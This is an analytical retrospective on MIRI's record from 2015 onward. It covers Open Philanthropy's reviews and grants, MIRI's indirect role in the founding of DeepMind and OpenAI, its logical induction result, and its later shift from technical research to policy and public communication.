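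The most detailed judgement came from Open Philanthropy when it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy believed MIRI had played an important role in publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem. It knew MIRI had written about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when Open Philanthropy believed very few others were paying it much attention. Its staff and technical advisors generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money in recognition of this. MIRI had also inspired or assisted other researchers, and had given substantial early support to two of Open Philanthropy's grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and the educational programme SPARC.

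Open Philanthropy reasoned that MIRI had done good in ways that would have been hard to predict, so it might do so again. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker because MIRI had changed both its leadership and its main activity since doing most of that good.

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It thought some researchers were reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. It mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff and thought more harm of this kind was possible.

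In the August post and in Soares's answer to the Google question, MIRI instead attributed the field's coolness to its past disappointments, or "winters". Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for a world without MIRI. If the winters were to blame, researchers would have been just as wary without MIRI, which was facing resistance it hadn't caused. If MIRI's manner was to blame, a more diplomatic messenger might have persuaded them sooner, as in the last row of the table.

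Open Philanthropy offered no survey or named examples to support its belief, but it was in a good position to hear what researchers thought and had no reason to invent a complaint about a group it was funding. The criticism is more notable because it stayed in after MIRI staff reviewed the page before publication. Tegmark's memory of two camps that thought each other crazy also supports this belief. According to an account in The Last Invention, much of the taboo faded once researchers saw that safety could mean concrete technical work instead of calls to stop. MIRI had helped create this stigma, but may also have helped remove it by turning to technical work in 2013.

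### Whether the influence was good

The people who spread the idea that machines might soon surpass humans also made some listeners want to build such machines. So far, this section has counted only the benefit of an earlier start for AI safety. If MIRI deserves credit for what Tallinn did after reading Yudkowsky, it also bears some responsibility for what others did after encountering the same idea.

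According to Timelines, MIRI gave a grant in 2008 to help found OpenCog, a project to build general AI. Its leader, Ben Goertzel, was then MIRI's director of research. MIRI later lost interest in the project, and Goertzel left his post at MIRI in 2010.

DeepMind matters far more. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations to MIRI in the winter of 2005–06, joined its board of advisors, and helped fund it until 2015. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference and secured his backing for DeepMind there. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Thiel met the company's three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. It was DeepMind's first significant investment.

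Hassabis had prepared for that first conversation for a year, and planned to win Thiel's interest by talking about chess. Someone that determined would probably have reached Thiel some other way. It is less certain that he could have found another investor, since few took general AI seriously in 2010. Tallinn's fund invested only in later rounds, and by his account it ended up with about 1% of the company. So MIRI's conference may have brought DeepMind's start forward by some months, or by much longer.

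Thiel's example also shows that MIRI had little control over the lessons its supporters drew. He has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", as quoted in a hostile New Statesman article about Yudkowsky (2025).

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew about that decision first-hand, but he also had a motive to tease one of his company's fiercest critics, and he gave no details that would let anyone check how much Yudkowsky mattered. The timing gives his claim about OpenAI some support, since Musk and Ilya Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and were among OpenAI's founders that December.

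Yudkowsky has condemned OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival, because he thinks it destroyed a spirit of cooperation that was just beginning to form. This shows that he did not want what happened, but it does not answer Altman's point, which is about the effects of Yudkowsky's work.

A better defence of MIRI is that companies stood to make enormous profits from advanced AI, so someone was likely to fund it before long, whereas almost nobody was paid to work on alignment in 2001. Removing one early enthusiast should therefore make less difference to AI development than to AI safety. This defence is limited because the same reasoning reduces MIRI's credit for the safety field. Tegmark might have held his conference without MIRI, just as Hassabis might have found funding without it.

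Another calculation with invented figures shows that MIRI could have either increased or reduced the time safety researchers have to prepare. If MIRI brought the shift of 2015 forward by 1.1 years and advanced AI forward by six months, they would have about seven months more than without MIRI. If it brought advanced AI forward by two years instead, they would have almost eleven months less.

Extra time also helps little if competition keeps companies from using what researchers learn. At a second FLI conference, in 2017, participants drew up a list of principles, one of which is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman and Amodei both signed the list. In The Last Invention, Tegmark reads some of the principles aloud and says the race between companies has since compromised nearly all of them.

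## Whether the research and the forecasts held up

A donation to MIRI in August 2015 would mostly pay for mathematics, so the case for giving depended heavily on the quality of MIRI's papers. At the time, Bensinger could cite little outside judgement of them. Reviewers, funders and MIRI itself have since said a good deal about how good the papers were.

### The seven papers

The post lists seven papers that fit Bensinger's count of peer-reviewed work since early 2014. Three were for the 2014 and 2015 meetings of AGI, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and two were for the AAAI's conferences in the same years. The other two were for ITP 2015, a conference on proof-checking software, and LORI-V, a conference on logic and rationality. MIRI had presented five of the papers when it published the count on 10 August. ITP met two weeks after that, and LORI-V met later in the year.

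The venues were slightly less prestigious than they sound. In the post, MIRI reports presenting "Corrigibility" at AAAI-15, "a leading academic conference in AI". Malo Bourgon's review of the year lists it more precisely as a paper at the conference's workshop on ethics and AI. Workshops run alongside the main programme, and their organisers usually review submissions less strictly. The AAAI-14 paper on cooperation between computer programs, which FLI's research priorities document cites, was probably a workshop paper too. That would leave five papers in the main programmes of specialist conferences and none in the main programme of a leading general AI conference.

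MIRI did better on its plan for "a few high-quality publications in elite venues". In 2016 the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's more selective meetings, accepted two papers with MIRI connections. One, by Jan Leike and MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, solves an old puzzle in game theory called the grain of truth problem. For two players to learn to predict each other, each must start out thinking the other's real strategy is possible, but the best reply to a given set of strategies often lies outside that set. The other paper, by Laurent Orseau and MIRI research associate Stuart Armstrong, is about interrupting a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption.

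### What logical induction solved

Bensinger's more demanding measure of success was moving problems from "unsolved in principle" to "solved in principle". Chess, for example, was solved in principle long before a machine beat a champion, because people knew that a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching every line of play. MIRI wanted solutions of that kind to problems that nobody had yet stated properly.

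Logical uncertainty was one of them. Standard probability theory treats anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic as certain of everything that follows from them. Someone who hasn't worked out the billionth digit of π should give about a 10% probability to its being 7, but the theory allows only 0 or 1, because the axioms determine the digit.

Bourgon describes two requirements for a better theory. Probabilities should respect known logical relationships, so if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1. They should also reflect patterns, so someone who has seen enough digits of π should expect 3 and 8 to appear equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI found an algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible.

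In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues met both requirements at once in their paper *Logical Induction*. They imagine a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price serves as the claim's probability. Each day a theorem prover announces new results and traders buy and sell. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the results so far leave open. Prices meet the paper's criterion if no trader can exploit them using a strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

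Both requirements follow from this one rule:

- Suppose the market keeps pricing "this program outputs 3" at 60 cents and "this program outputs 7" at 50 cents, for one program after another. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.10 and pays out at most $1, for a sure profit of at least 10 cents every time.
- Suppose it keeps charging 20 cents for the claim that some distant digit of π is 7. If one such digit in ten is a 7, a seller makes an average of 10 cents a share, and can survive bad runs by keeping the first stakes small.

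Either mistake would let a simple trader grow rich without limit, so neither can persist in prices that meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, though it is far too slow to use. This is the kind of progress Bensinger had described, and it is MIRI's clearest success by the August post's standard.

It was also only one of the six problems in MIRI's agenda. Bourgon reports that in 2015 MIRI made more progress than it had expected on logical uncertainty and on modelling a world that contains the reasoner. Progress on decision theory and on trusting a smarter successor was about what MIRI had expected, as was progress on value learning, where it had expected little. MIRI made less progress on corrigibility than it had hoped, and Bourgon thought the problem might be less tractable than it had seemed. MIRI was grading its own work, though,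 and Bensinger had proposed that the wider AI community should judge it too.

### The outside review of 2016

Bensinger had advised sceptics to wait a year or two, and those who did got a review in 2016. Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, found its work unusually hard to assess, and organised a much larger investigation than an individual donor could have managed. Open Philanthropy lists the August post among its sources.

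Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about systems like themselves. Open Philanthropy sent each of the first four to two of its four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft FLI's research priorities document and now worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

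Most reviewers thought MIRI's work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' view by comparing all five results to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially better. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. The five results were only part of its output, but it had chosen them as some of its best.

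One paper did much better than the rest. In "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", one of the seven Bensinger had counted, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used proof-checking software to describe an endless chain of reasoning systems, each able to trust the next. Its outside reviewer found it technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one person with the right background to review it. Opinions were very mixed on another paper, an unfinished one by Vanessa Kosoy about estimating answers that would take too much computation to work out exactly. A revised version under a similar title came out in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020.

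The review also had a serious gap, because none of the eight outside reviewers saw its fifth item, logical induction, which later changed Open Philanthropy's mind about funding. MIRI had not yet written up the result and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, though Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. They weren't impressed, and if MIRI was right about the reason, the bad reviews are weak evidence against its work. But Bensinger had told sceptical donors to wait for favourable reviews from the academic community. If busy experts can't recognise good work of this kind, that was poor advice, and donors had no other independent way to tell good work from bad.

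The advisors' doubts about relevance are harder to answer, because better explanations of the proofs wouldn't remove them. Most did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario seems to be happening. Systems built with deep learning write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

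Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of its assessment of the research. It gave the smaller sum partly because that assessment might be wrong, partly because MIRI's staff had spent so much time on the review, and partly because of MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment. A donor who knew only the amount could easily have mistaken the grant for an endorsement of the mathematics.

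### Dewey's estimate and the larger grants

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts about the research, and Dewey (2017) set out his own in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. "Highly reliable agent design" covers the agenda's four most mathematical problems, including logical uncertainty and decision theory. Dewey restated the case for working on them, which is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes capable enough, and even minor design mistakes could then be catastrophic. On this argument, designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many such mistakes, so they need that account first.

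Dewey accepted much of this, including the need for a description of an advanced system that would justify confidence in it, but he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide one. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known example, a theoretical agent called AIXI, had at most inspired some researchers. He put the chance that MIRI's work, once mature, would significantly help to build aligned systems at about 20% if people did little other alignment research. He then lowered it to about 10% because he expected alignment to come mostly from other methods, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

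Soares replied in the comments that MIRI did not expect every bug to be fatal. He meant early choices that look small but prove very hard to undo, such as the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which has caused security holes for decades. A reader added that Christiano's rival approach might look more promising only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code. AI companies later trained their chatbots partly on human demonstrations and ratings, a method related to what Dewey had in mind but cruder. This supports Dewey's guess about where the field was heading, but it doesn't show that such methods will keep much more capable systems safe.

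His other main reason was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. He saw a weakness in this argument, since he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was an important step forward in philosophy even though hardly any professional philosophers had taken it up. He still trusted the argument because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable experts in AI.

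In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value was now much stronger. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made other grants in the field. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes the award as by far its largest to that date, intended to cover about half of its budget. To its credit, MIRI quoted the sceptical sentence in full.

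Open Philanthropy followed its 2017 grant with another, which reached $2,652,500 over two years after an increase in November 2019. It saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly two-thirds of its support that year, though some of this may have been instalments of earlier awards. The growth in funding therefore shows that a careful funder thought MIRI a good bet, but not that it had come to think the research was probably useful.

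### The forecasts

Bensinger expected other organisations to take up alignment eventually, and they did. By 2017 Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI, was publishing on corrigibility and value learning. MIRI had counted fewer than five people working full-time on alignment in 2014. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a generous estimate of 300 technical AI safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on AI. One alignment workshop in December 2025 drew more than 300 people, according to *AI in 2025*, a post by the research organisation FAR.AI.

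Little of the growth reached agent foundations research, MIRI's own speciality. In comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), people who wanted to continue this research complained that it no longer had an institutional home. Several former MIRI members had applied for funding as a network and received little.

He was also right that papers on alignment would become easier to publish, but MIRI made less use of this than he had planned. It had hoped that prominent publications would attract outside evaluations, but in the following years it began keeping most of its research private by default, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. That policy left the wider AI community unable to judge most of MIRI's work, and so removed half of Bensinger's test of success.

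The forecast about money held up well. Bensinger saw a good chance that large donors would close MIRI's funding gap in the coming years. MIRI (2025) reports that generous support in 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser while spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. Its next fundraiser, in December 2025, sought $6 million to restore two years of reserves. It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI's reserves roughly tripled after two further gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

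Soares had made a bolder prediction earlier in the summer of 2015, in a post titled *MIRI Fundraiser* and subtitled "Why now matters". He wrote that he would very likely take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years. Money doubles in five years if it grows by about 15% a year, so he was claiming that getting funds early was worth at least 15% a year to MIRI. One reason was that big funders would probably arrive and make later donations less necessary. The other was that the field had not yet settled on its methods, so MIRI could still influence them if it grew quickly.

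His first reason proved correct, but the second is much more doubtful. Russell and others took up value alignment and corrigibility, which MIRI had helped define, but few of them adopted the mathematics most of MIRI's researchers were working on. With $10 million in 2015, MIRI might have won more of them over, or it might have produced more papers that they ignored. $20 million in 2020 would have arrived when MIRI was short of plans rather than money. So Soares's preference makes sense from MIRI's side, but a donor could accept it and still doubt that either sum would have achieved much.

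A small donor commented on the post that they couldn't judge MIRI's work and would feel safer giving once mainstream researchers were more involved, but that by then, on Soares's argument, the money would do less good. Bensinger's advice to wait for outside reviews and Soares's advice to give at once were both reasonable, but they conflicted.

### What MIRI came to think

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new, mostly private programme, which looked for ways to build AI that people could understand and align from the start, without relying on deep learning. At the end of 2020 Soares judged that the programme had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he explains that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, and that he didn't know whether to blame the theory, its execution or the difficulty of the subject. Some staff left, and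 MIRI held no winter fundraiser because it wanted to have firmer plans to show donors first.

The failed programme was different from the one MIRI had advertised in 2015, so this verdict can be misread. MIRI continued some Agent Foundations research alongside it, and described several new results enthusiastically in the same update. But the 2015 donors were funding a team as well as an agenda, and within two years its leaders had decided that something else was more promising.

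MIRI now says that technical research stopped being its main focus in about 2022. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI explained that it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. It made public communication and policy its new priority, and in a post on its communications strategy that May, it also ranked research on technical governance above alignment research. MIRI was returning to persuading the public, which it had largely left to others in 2013.

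On its website, MIRI now describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem and says it played a central role in building the field, but adds that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". In the 2025 appeal, it relied mainly on newer work: Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, meetings with policymakers and a draft international agreement. It thought it was too early to be confident about the book's impact, but reported that members of the US Congress had found the book valuable. In the 2026 announcement, MIRI thanks donors for supporting it after a large change of strategy and makes no claims for its earlier research.

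Readers of the 2025 appeal asked much the same questions as Fritz and Tager had ten years before. One commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of outputs and costs, and asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee wrote that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send less of their money to MIRI.

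People who know the mathematics well still disagree about its value. In the comments on *What just happened*, an August 2026 retrospective on the alignment field, an early contributor whose result underlies one of MIRI's papers on cooperation called agent foundations an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, but saw little connection between it and the AI that companies are building now. Another commenter doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory. The retrospective's author replied that physics and biology must have looked equally messy before Newton and Darwin, and that very few people had seriously tried to find such a theory for intelligence. That is a fair reason for some people to keep looking, but it would have been just as fair in 2015, and MIRI's results since then have done little to strengthen it for AI built with deep learning.
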